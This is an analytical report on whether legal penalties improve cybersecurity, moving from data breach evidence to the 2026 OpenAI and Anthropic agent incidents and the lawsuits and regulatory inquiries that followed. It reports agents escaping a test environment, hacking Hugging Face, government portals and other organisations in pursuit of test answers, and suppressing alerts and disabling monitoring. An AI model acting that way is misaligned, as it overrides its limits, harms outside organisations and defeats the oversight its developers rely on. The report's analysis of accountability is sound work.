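Nationally, the share of adverts that listed security skills in exposed industries rose from 1.06% in 2015 to 1.74% in 2020, or 0.68 percentage points. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because demand for security staff was growing everywhere. In less exposed industries, the share rose from 1.32% to 1.45%, or 0.13 points. Subtracting this from 0.68 leaves 0.55 points that the general growth does not explain. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the legal changes the share would have risen by the same amount in both groups. The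 shares had risen at similar rates until 2015, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

The full analysis makes this comparison within each of more than 220 local job markets, so that a boom in London, for instance, does not distort the result.

| Period | Extra security adverts in exposed industries | Same comparison within individual firms |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2015 change | 26% | 37% |
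| After the 2018 change | 52% | 73% |

The figures for individual firms come from a separate sample of about 4,000. Both increases were small in absolute terms. About 1% of adverts in the local markets asked for security skills in 2015, so a 52% rise meant roughly five more in every thousand. In the sample of firms, the average share was 0.14%, so a 73% rise meant about one more in every thousand. The estimates are also imprecise, and the margin of error around the 52% runs from about 21% to 83%.

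The response was concentrated in firms that depended on data. Koutroumpis and colleagues ranked firms by the digital skills they had advertised for between 2012 and 2015, using eight kinds of skill that included database management, cloud computing and data mining. The more data-intensive half advertised for more security staff after both changes, while the other half showed no significant change. We would expect this pattern if fear of data protection law caused the hiring, because the law posed little risk to firms with little data.

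After 2018, demand for security skills doubled among firms with large cash reserves but stopped growing among firms with small ones. The threat of large fines may therefore not improve security at firms that cannot afford to spend more on it.

The stricter rules also seem to have led to fewer new firms and more closures in exposed industries. In a typical year, new firms equalled about 12% of existing ones and about 7% of firms closed. In exposed industries, the rate of new firms fell by 1.4 percentage points after 2018. The closure rate rose by 0.9 points after 2015 and stayed 0.7 points higher after 2018. Some of the closures may have been intended, because the 2015 change targeted nuisance marketing, but new firms with sound practices probably suffered too.

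### Whether fines explain the British hiring

The 2015 change is a weak test of fines for poor security. It removed the need to prove distress only under the rules on marketing calls, texts and emails, not under the law that requires firms to protect personal data. Making it easier for the ICO to fine nuisance callers gave banks no obvious reason to hire malware analysts. The GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016 with two years for firms to prepare, gave them a much better reason. The 26% rise therefore probably reflects preparation for the GDPR more than the 2015 change. Koutroumpis and colleagues acknowledge that the two events overlapped.

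Besides fines, the GDPR brought a duty to report serious breaches to the ICO within 72 hours, which required staff who could detect them. Many firms also had to appoint data protection officers. These duties fell most heavily on the data-intensive firms that had most to fear from fines, so comparing industries cannot separate the effect of the duties from the effect of the fines. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) similarly concludes that the law gives firms a reason to improve security but that the effect of its notification duty is hard to distinguish from that of the rest of the law.

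The list of security skills makes this problem worse because it includes "data privacy" and "information governance", so an advert for someone to write privacy notices could count as security hiring. Even a real security job may go unfilled, or the new employee may achieve little. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which security investment reduced breaches at less digital organisations but was followed by more breaches at highly digital ones, perhaps because hackers took the investment as a sign that there was something worth stealing.

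The timing also casts doubt on the effect of penalties. In the national figures, the gap between the two groups of industries was only about 0.1 points in 2018 and 0.26 in 2019, then jumped to 0.55 in 2020, when the pandemic sent office workers home and banks needed to secure home working more than factories did. Koutroumpis and colleagues partly address this by looking at service industries alone, where the effect after 2018 was still 42%, but home working also varied a good deal within services.

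The ranking could place an industry among the highly exposed even if the ICO had seldom punished anyone in it, because the 5,783 cases included only about 37 fines and almost all the rest ended in advice or a request for a single action. However, the effects became slightly larger when the analysis gave more weight to fines and other strict measures, as one would expect if firms feared fines.

French figures suggest that the GDPR's effect may have been temporary. *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that 14.2% of French companies with at least ten employees had updated their security protocols in the year before a 2015 survey. The share was 18.3% in 2019, after the law took effect, and 12.1% in 2022. CNIL, which enforces the law in France, interprets this as a sign that the GDPR reduced underinvestment. But the share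 was lower in 2022 than in 2015, which fits a burst of preparation better than a lasting change. The figures also lack a comparison group.

Even if fines caused the whole British increase, and 52% more adverts meant 52% more spending, the increase could be too small or too large, depending on how much breaches harm outsiders. In CNIL's example, which uses Gordon and Loeb's standard economic model, a firm that would lose €400,000 in a breach spends €60,000 on security. If the harm to outsiders is a fifth of the firm's own loss, the best amount for society is about €75,000, and a 52% increase would overshoot it. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, the best amount is about €126,000, and the same increase would close slightly less than half the gap.

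### Whether breaches or identity theft fell

Security spending matters only if it prevents harm. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used identity theft reports to the FTC and differences in when states passed their laws to find that the laws cut identity theft by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause. If the laws affected only thefts caused by breaches, those thefts would have fallen by at least 17%.

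The estimate is fragile. An earlier version by Romanosky and colleagues (2008) found no statistically significant effect. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) later estimated a 2.5% fall in identity theft. A fall in identity theft also doesn't show that firms became more secure. People who learn of a breach can cancel their cards or freeze their credit files, which prevents thefts even if the firm changes nothing.

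*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) compared breaches in states before and after they adopted notification laws, using data from 2005 to 2019. It found no fall in the number or size of breaches for any kind of firm, breach or law, and no fall in the misuse of data over the longer term. Other researchers, who also used differences in when states adopted their laws, have found a significant reduction in breaches.

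Both sides depend on lists of publicly known breaches. A disclosure law makes firms reveal breaches they would once have hidden, so the known number can rise while the true number falls. The lack of a visible fall is therefore weaker evidence against a benefit than it first appears.

*Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) followed 4,622 American organisations after a first breach and reported up to 50% fewer further breaches where state law let victims sue. This would be the best evidence that the prospect of paying prevents breaches, but the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The 50% comes from dividing an estimated reduction of 0.054 breaches a year by 0.108, a baseline produced by the paper's statistical model. The actual average in the data was only 0.036, and a reduction larger than the average cannot be typical.

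*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) reached a different conclusion about lawsuits. It compared each state that passed a law with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the law passed. Requiring firms to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while a right to sue had only a small effect. Buckman and colleagues found that a duty to notify the state's attorney general had no significant effect on repeat breaches. Both studies could be right, since one measures identity theft and the other repeat breaches, but together they don't show whether regulators or private lawsuits do more to prevent harm.

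Under American health privacy law, reports of large breaches rose by nearly a fifth from 2022 to 2024, although the regulator went on collecting penalties. Hackers may have become more active and hospitals better at noticing them, so the rise does not show that the penalties failed. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) compares health privacy law and the GDPR with the payment card industry's own security standard, and finds that the industry standard is weakly enforced and that compliance with it is low. The comparison cannot show that weak enforcement caused the low compliance, because the three systems differ in too many other ways.

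### How lawsuits can make security worse

A firm that expects lawsuits has a reason to avoid creating evidence against itself. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that fear of lawsuits now shapes how American firms investigate breaches. A lawyer usually hires the outside investigators so that the firm can claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice out of court. Judges have sometimes rejected the claim and ordered firms to hand over the investigators' reports. Lawyers have responded by telling investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report.

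The people repairing the system may then have no full written account of what went wrong, and insurers and other firms lose a chance to learn from the breach. The argument rests largely on what people who handle breaches told the three researchers. Their accounts are good evidence that the practice exists, but they don't show how many later breaches it causes. Still, the incentive to avoid written records would be clear to any lawyer who read the ICO's decision against Capita, which drew on the company's own repeated warnings about a weakness.

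Bana and colleagues cite evidence from Foerderer and Schuetz that listed companies time their breach announcements for busy news days, when fewer people will notice. This weakens the public scrutiny that pushed breached firms towards hiring security staff.

Large penalties may also discourage disclosure. Sullivan and Maniff found in 2016, according to Murciano-Goroff, that disclosure laws reduced identity theft more where they capped the civil penalty for a breach. One explanation is that firms facing smaller penalties told their customers sooner. A cap also weakens the incentive to prevent breaches, so the finding does not show that lower penalties are better overall. It does suggest that penalties for careless security and penalties for failing to disclose breaches can work against each other.

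One remedy is to require a written record, as the FTC did by imposing outside assessments on Equifax. A firm under such an order cannot keep its weaknesses out of writing, but it may still choose not to look very hard for them between assessments.

### Have penalties ever worked?

The answer depends on what counts as working.

| Possible effect | Did it happen? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The threat of large fines made data-intensive firms seek more security staff | Probably | Moderate |
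| Disclosure laws made firms take more precautions | Yes, but only slightly where measured | Moderate |
| Disclosure laws reduced identity theft | Probably, by a few per cent | Low to moderate |
| Fines made the fined firms more secure | Plausible, but shown only in single cases | Low |
| Fines reduced the number of breaches | Not shown | Low |

The results in the first row are stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone. The firms that responded were those with the most data and therefore the most to fear, and the effect grew when strict measures counted for more. The GDPR's other duties could explain part of that pattern, perhaps most of it, but firms would have had less reason to take those duties seriously without fines behind them. It is more likely than not that the threat of large fines raised security hiring in Britain, though the increase could be well below 52%.

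Koutroumpis and colleagues also show that the ICO gradually imposed fewer fines and other strict measures on businesses after Parliament raised the maximum fine, so the rise came as fines were becoming rarer. Firms seem to have reacted to the size of the largest possible fine rather than to the small chance of paying one. This reaction may fade as they learn how rarely the ICO fines anyone.

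## The OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents of 2026

As of December 6, 2026, no court or regulator was known to have made OpenAI or Anthropic pay a penalty for that summer's agent incidents. California and a nonprofit group were suing OpenAI, and the European Commission and the FTC were seeking information from both companies. Some of the laws involved are decades old, and others took effect only in 2026.

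### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in an environment without direct internet access, and left out some of the safeguards in its products to see the most the models could do. Agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

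The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and no human had told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed it would not be enough, and the intrusion did not improve their scores. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

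Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. In a statement first issued in July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

That is a small loss of data compared with the breaches at Equifax or Capita. But the agents also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and could have used it to do far more than look for test answers. California, like the ICO in its recent breach cases, stresses the harm that could have occurred.

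OpenAI had some warning of the attack. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system and let testing resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says its current monitoring system, which it was not using on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The ICO held similar repeated warnings against Capita, and OpenAI's admissions will make it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

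Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In both versions, OpenAI found out days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

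Anthropic's model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Anthropic found these intrusions itself when it reviewed its test records.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

After the attack, OpenAI began searching its training and testing records for other incidents, and by September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or disrupted its services. OpenAI says that it also sends notices in doubtful cases, and that a notice does not mean an agent saw private information or compromised a system. Far fewer than a hundred of the organisations notified so far may therefore be victims, but the search was incomplete and OpenAI expected to send more notices.

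Four of the organisations were Australian government bodies. In June, OpenAI's agents used their websites in unauthorised ways during research tasks, including one to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says the agents did not access any individual's medical or crime records. Its reviewers found the activity in mid-August, and the company notified the four bodies between September 10 and 24, roughly four to six weeks later.

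Other organisations may have lost more. California alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

The search covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs OpenAI more than half a million dollars a day. OpenAI is searching even though every incident it finds could lead to a case against it, which suggests that other motives can outweigh the fear of penalties, at least after a notorious incident. In its first month, the search found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

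However, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on September 7 that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

Two days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter that raised the possibility of a federal crime. The letter also questioned the independence of the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Citing the *New York Times*, it said OpenAI had dictated the terms and given the investigators data on only one week of the agents' activity. The FTC's orders against Equifax and Facebook guarded against this problem by requiring assessors to work independently.

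### California's suit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The BBC reported that it appeared to be the first such suit by an American state, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). At least eight states had already mentioned the hacking in wider suits about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

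California makes two claims. The first is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop activity that interferes with a right the whole community shares. Typical examples are blocked roads and factory fumes. California argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. If a court agrees, it can order OpenAI to end the danger. California doesn't have to show that any particular consumer lost money.

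The second claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed protections and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. Equifax and SolarWinds faced similar accusations over their published assurances. California may find it easier to prove that OpenAI's assurances were false than what a reasonable AI testing environment looks like.

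According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference suggests concealment, though how strongly depends on what each number includes. An agent that ignores an instruction inside a closed test could count as a loss of control even if nobody outside the company was at risk. California says it cannot judge because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents.

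OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. He also told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so.

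The point about other labs may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every lab had identified was foreseeable, and foreseeability is central to California's case.

California is seeking an injunction, the return of any money that OpenAI obtained improperly, civil penalties, and disgorgement, which means giving up the profits from the alleged violations. Disgorgement could be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the model that drove the attack. California would have to trace profits to the testing programme or to customers who trusted the company's assurances.

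### What counts as one violation

The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two defendants, each violation could cost up to $5,000, so the maximum depends almost entirely on the number of violations. The table uses figures from the case where they exist, but the numbers of statements and users are invented.

| One violation for each... | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
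| Misleading statement | 50 (invented) | $250,000 |
| Loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Organisation notified | 100 | $500,000 |
| Agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Californian user of OpenAI's products | 10 million (invented) | $50 billion |

The maximum penalty for the same conduct is 125,000 times as large if violations are counted by user rather than by incident. The penalty in New Mexico's privacy case against Meta also depended on how the jurors counted violations.

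California's courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who heard a misrepresentation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation per person, regardless of how many misrepresentations that person heard. If a court applied that rule to OpenAI, California would need evidence of how many people saw the company's assurances about testing. Probably few ChatGPT users have read a technical document about test environments, so the count could be large but still well below the number of users.

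The amount per violation is also flexible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. A judge facing millions of violations by OpenAI could choose a much smaller amount for each.

Only the Unfair Competition Law claim carries these penalties. If California wins only its public nuisance claim, OpenAI might have to make expensive changes to its testing without paying any civil penalty.

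### The nonprofit's suit and the autonomy defence

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had sued the same two defendants seven weeks earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), its complaint, dated September 29, relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data from Hugging Face and introducing a "computer contaminant", the law's term for harmful code.

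Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff. The rule removes a natural defence for developers whose agents cause harm. It also covers deployers, so a bank could not escape liability by arguing that an agent it had bought acted on its own.

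The rule still lets a defendant argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame. LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". If an engineer starts a test honestly believing that the agents cannot reach the internet, the company cannot blame the agents, but it can still argue that none of its staff knew about any intrusion. LASST's best answer is probably that OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May and that the company resumed testing in July after an outage the agents had caused.

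LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers seek compensation, and LASST did not own Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face has a more direct claim, but it has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating.

The suit seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST loses because it was the wrong plaintiff, future victims of agents can still use the autonomy rule. California may also try to use it, although the rule covers harm to "the plaintiff" and the state is suing on behalf of the public.

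### The European route

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies that provide the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

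In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, revealed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), presented the requests as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

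Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could begin that month. Faisal (2026) noted in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision might slip into January. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law.

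The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with up to €800 million under the GDPR's 4% ceiling.

A fine would also be lawful only if the Act covers the tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether it does. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never put the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack on the market, so it has a strong argument that the exemption applies.

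The Commission could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and that OpenAI's July statement implies Sol was already available by distinguishing it from a "pre-release model". It could also answer that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. OpenAI could reply that this exclusion is about planned trials outside a laboratory, not tests from which agents escape. That reading fits the wording better, but it would let a developer avoid the Act because its containment had failed.

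Timing is a further difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The Commission may therefore prefer a case about what the companies did after that date, including how they answered its questions. The Act allows a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which would be easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

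### The FTC and the state AI laws

The FTC began investigating in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

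Since the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first offence, a consent order is more likely than a large payment. Any case would probably concern what the companies told their customers, but the owners of the computers the agents entered were often not customers.

California also has a law specifically for developers of the most powerful AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, report certain incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The act's penalties apply only to developers above that revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can seek them, and they can reach $1 million per violation.

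The incident reporting rule is narrow. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have caused either. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring is also reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could therefore have a sound legal basis for not reporting most of its 80 incidents under this law.

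The duty to follow a published framework may be more useful to California, which already alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If each of the 80 incidents counted as a separate failure to follow the framework, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, 200 times the $400,000 available for the same incidents under the Unfair Competition Law. But the title page of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state may still rely on the AI law indirectly, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" competition.

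New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to apply to the incidents of 2026. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's maximum rises with a company's revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the penalty could matter only if there were many violations.

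### What the companies changed before any penalty

OpenAI made its largest known changes in the first weeks after the attack, before LASST or California sued.

- **By late July** it had tightened controls on its research systems, at some cost to the speed of its work. It had also deactivated and encrypted the model that drove the attack.
- **In August** it described a pause in one kind of training for its newest models. The halt lasted two weeks, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). On August 26 the largest planned training run was still on hold.
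- **By August 26** it required monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- **On September 16** it introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intended. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on incidents from the previous six months.

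Anthropic's review of its test runs was also voluntary, and it brought to light intrusions that two of the victims had missed.

The sequence resembles Equifax's, where spending on technology rose before the settlement. Fear of penalties may have contributed here too, since the FTC was already investigating that summer and any large company would have expected lawsuits. But OpenAI would have had reason to want better containment even if nobody could sue it, because its agents had taken administrator control of part of its network. The company also says that some of the new safeguards were a response to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

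Outside pressure is a more likely explanation for the disclosure system. OpenAI announced it nine days after the report about the German wiki and a week after Senator Blumenthal's letter. The system is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which incidents meet its criteria and could later narrow those criteria. A court order could make disclosure compulsory.

The pause is also relevant to a coalition of states' demand that OpenAI stop its risky tests until it could run them in a controlled way. OpenAI stopped some training voluntarily and says the delays and extra work came at significant cost. It also chose when to restart, whereas under an injunction it might first have to satisfy a judge that its tests were safe.

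### Where each proceeding stood on December 6, 2026

| Proceeding | Stage | Remedy sought or available | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California against OpenAI | Suit filed November 16 | Injunction, restitution, disgorgement, up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant | OpenAI's formal response |
| LASST against OpenAI | Complaint dated September 29 | Court order against further hacking | A ruling on whether the claim can proceed, if OpenAI challenges it |
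| Other states against OpenAI | At least eight suits by mid-October | Remedies under state consumer law; hacking is only one of the complaints | Early rulings on which claims can proceed |
| Alabama's investigation of OpenAI | Subpoena issued | None yet | Alabama's decision on whether to sue |
| European Commission, both companies | Assessing replies to information requests | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Decision on formal proceedings, possibly in December or January |
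| FTC, both companies | Subpoenas and demands for testimony | None yet; a consent order is possible | The FTC's decision on whether to bring a case |

Of these proceedings, only the European and FTC inquiries involve Anthropic. Its model entered fewer organisations than OpenAI's agents did, and Anthropic found the intrusions itself, whereas the victim detected OpenAI's best-known incident. Anthropic may have been treated more leniently because it found and disclosed its incidents first, but the greater scale of OpenAI's incidents could equally explain the difference.

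## Estimating the likelihood and size of penalties for agent incidents

A developer whose agent enters an outside organisation's systems has roughly a 1% chance of paying a penalty for it within three years. For the Hugging Face attack, which is already in court, the chance is about 50%. Both estimates start from the record on data breaches and adjust for how agent incidents differ. Some adjustments are guesses, and the real chances could be several times higher or lower.

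### What carries over from breaches

The authorities that penalize data breaches would also bring most of the cases over agent incidents, under many of the same laws. California is suing OpenAI under the state's general consumer law, and the ICO could fine a developer under the GDPR if an agent took personal data. These authorities will probably also enforce the laws in similar ways. In data breach cases, they have found lies and failures to disclose easier to prove than poor security, they have typically taken about two years from discovery to payment, and their final fines have been a small part of the legal maximum.

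A breached firm can present itself as the victim of a crime, as Capita did, but a developer whose agents were the intruders cannot. However, legislators wrote most breach law for firms that lose data they hold, and a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's server may hold none of the data involved.

### Reasons to expect fewer or smaller penalties

An agent can break into a system without reaching any personal data. In one of the Australian incidents of June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It may have been the first AI agent known to have hacked a government website, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had reached only aggregate data and file names, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's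 Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. If so, a regulator who had to show harm to individuals would have little evidence of it. In Kesan and Zhang's sample, incidents that involved no sensitive personal information rarely led to lawsuits.

Many victims will also fail to notice an intrusion, as at least two of Anthropic's three victims did. Developers may miss incidents too. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

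The best legal argument for leniency is that a firm should be able to tell what the law requires before it is penalized for breaking it. American judges have accepted versions of this argument twice, when they threw out the FTC's order against LabMD and the SEC's accounting claim against SolarWinds. SEC Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda objected on similar grounds when the agency penalized victims of the SolarWinds hack. No law yet specifies how securely a developer must isolate an agent during a test, and some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such tests.

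### Reasons to expect more or larger penalties

California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also seems skeptical of that argument. In September he rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw, a reservation that helps users and deployers more than developers.

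Developers will also find it harder to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using advanced agents will increasingly have to show that they took reasonable protective measures, as people come to see attacks by agents as foreseeable. Monroy, a consultant at Verdict Insight Partners, argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If he is right, a plaintiff would have to prove little more than the incident itself. Few breach cases reach a jury, but defendants who fear a jury verdict will pay more to settle.

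Leading developers can also afford large penalties, and penalty caps based on turnover rise as they grow. These developers also attract more attention than most breached firms. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of the Australian Parliament for the Medicare incident (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). That month, another OpenAI employee resigned publicly over the company's approach to safety (Ruberry, 2026, *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*). Staff who leave in protest can reveal incidents that no outsider detected, which raises the chance of discovery.

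### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic described its own exposure in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run autonomously for days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). They could delete data or carry out financial transactions that are hard to reverse. The company expects that customers and users may bring claims, and says the caps on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate", as Free Press Journal reported. It also regards three legal questions as open:

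- whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms;
- whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else;
- when an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it.

Companies that sell shares must disclose their risks and can be sued over any they omit, so the warning does not show that Anthropic thinks such claims are likely. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The remark about liability caps is more informative than the length of the risk section. If caps like the one CrowdStrike relies on against Delta turn out to be weaker for agents, estimates based on payments by ordinary software makers will be too low.

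Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" on the whole industry. An incident at one company may therefore raise the expected penalty for others.

### The count so far

| Group of incidents | Number | Main uncertainty | Penalties by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations OpenAI notified | more than 100 | Includes doubtful cases | None known |
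| OpenAI's losses of control in testing | more than 80 | Some may have stayed inside the test | None known |
| Incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly | 27 | Overlaps with the groups above | None known |
| Organisations Anthropic's model entered | 3 | Found in a review of past tests | None known |
| Binance theft | 1 | The AI tool may not have been an agent | None known |

Incident databases don't make the count much more complete. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it misses incidents that appear only in a developer's records.

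The payments most similar to penalties for agent incidents involved systems that are not quite agents in this sense. Cruise paid $2.1 million in fines for withholding facts about a collision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline in 2024 to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot, which only answered questions, was responsible for its own actions.

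A count of zero penalties can be weaker evidence of leniency than it looks. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. OpenAI has disclosed 27 incidents and Anthropic three, so under this rule, zero penalties in 30 incidents would mean the penalty rate is probably below 10%.

But the incidents are too recent for that. Of the eight well-known breach penalties timed earlier, only SK Telecom's came within five months of discovery. If penalties for agent incidents take as long, about an eighth of them would have arrived by now, and the limit rises from 10% to about 80%. The incidents are also not independent, since two companies account for all 30 and one case could cover many of them. The count so far shows only that authorities do not penalize most agent incidents immediately.

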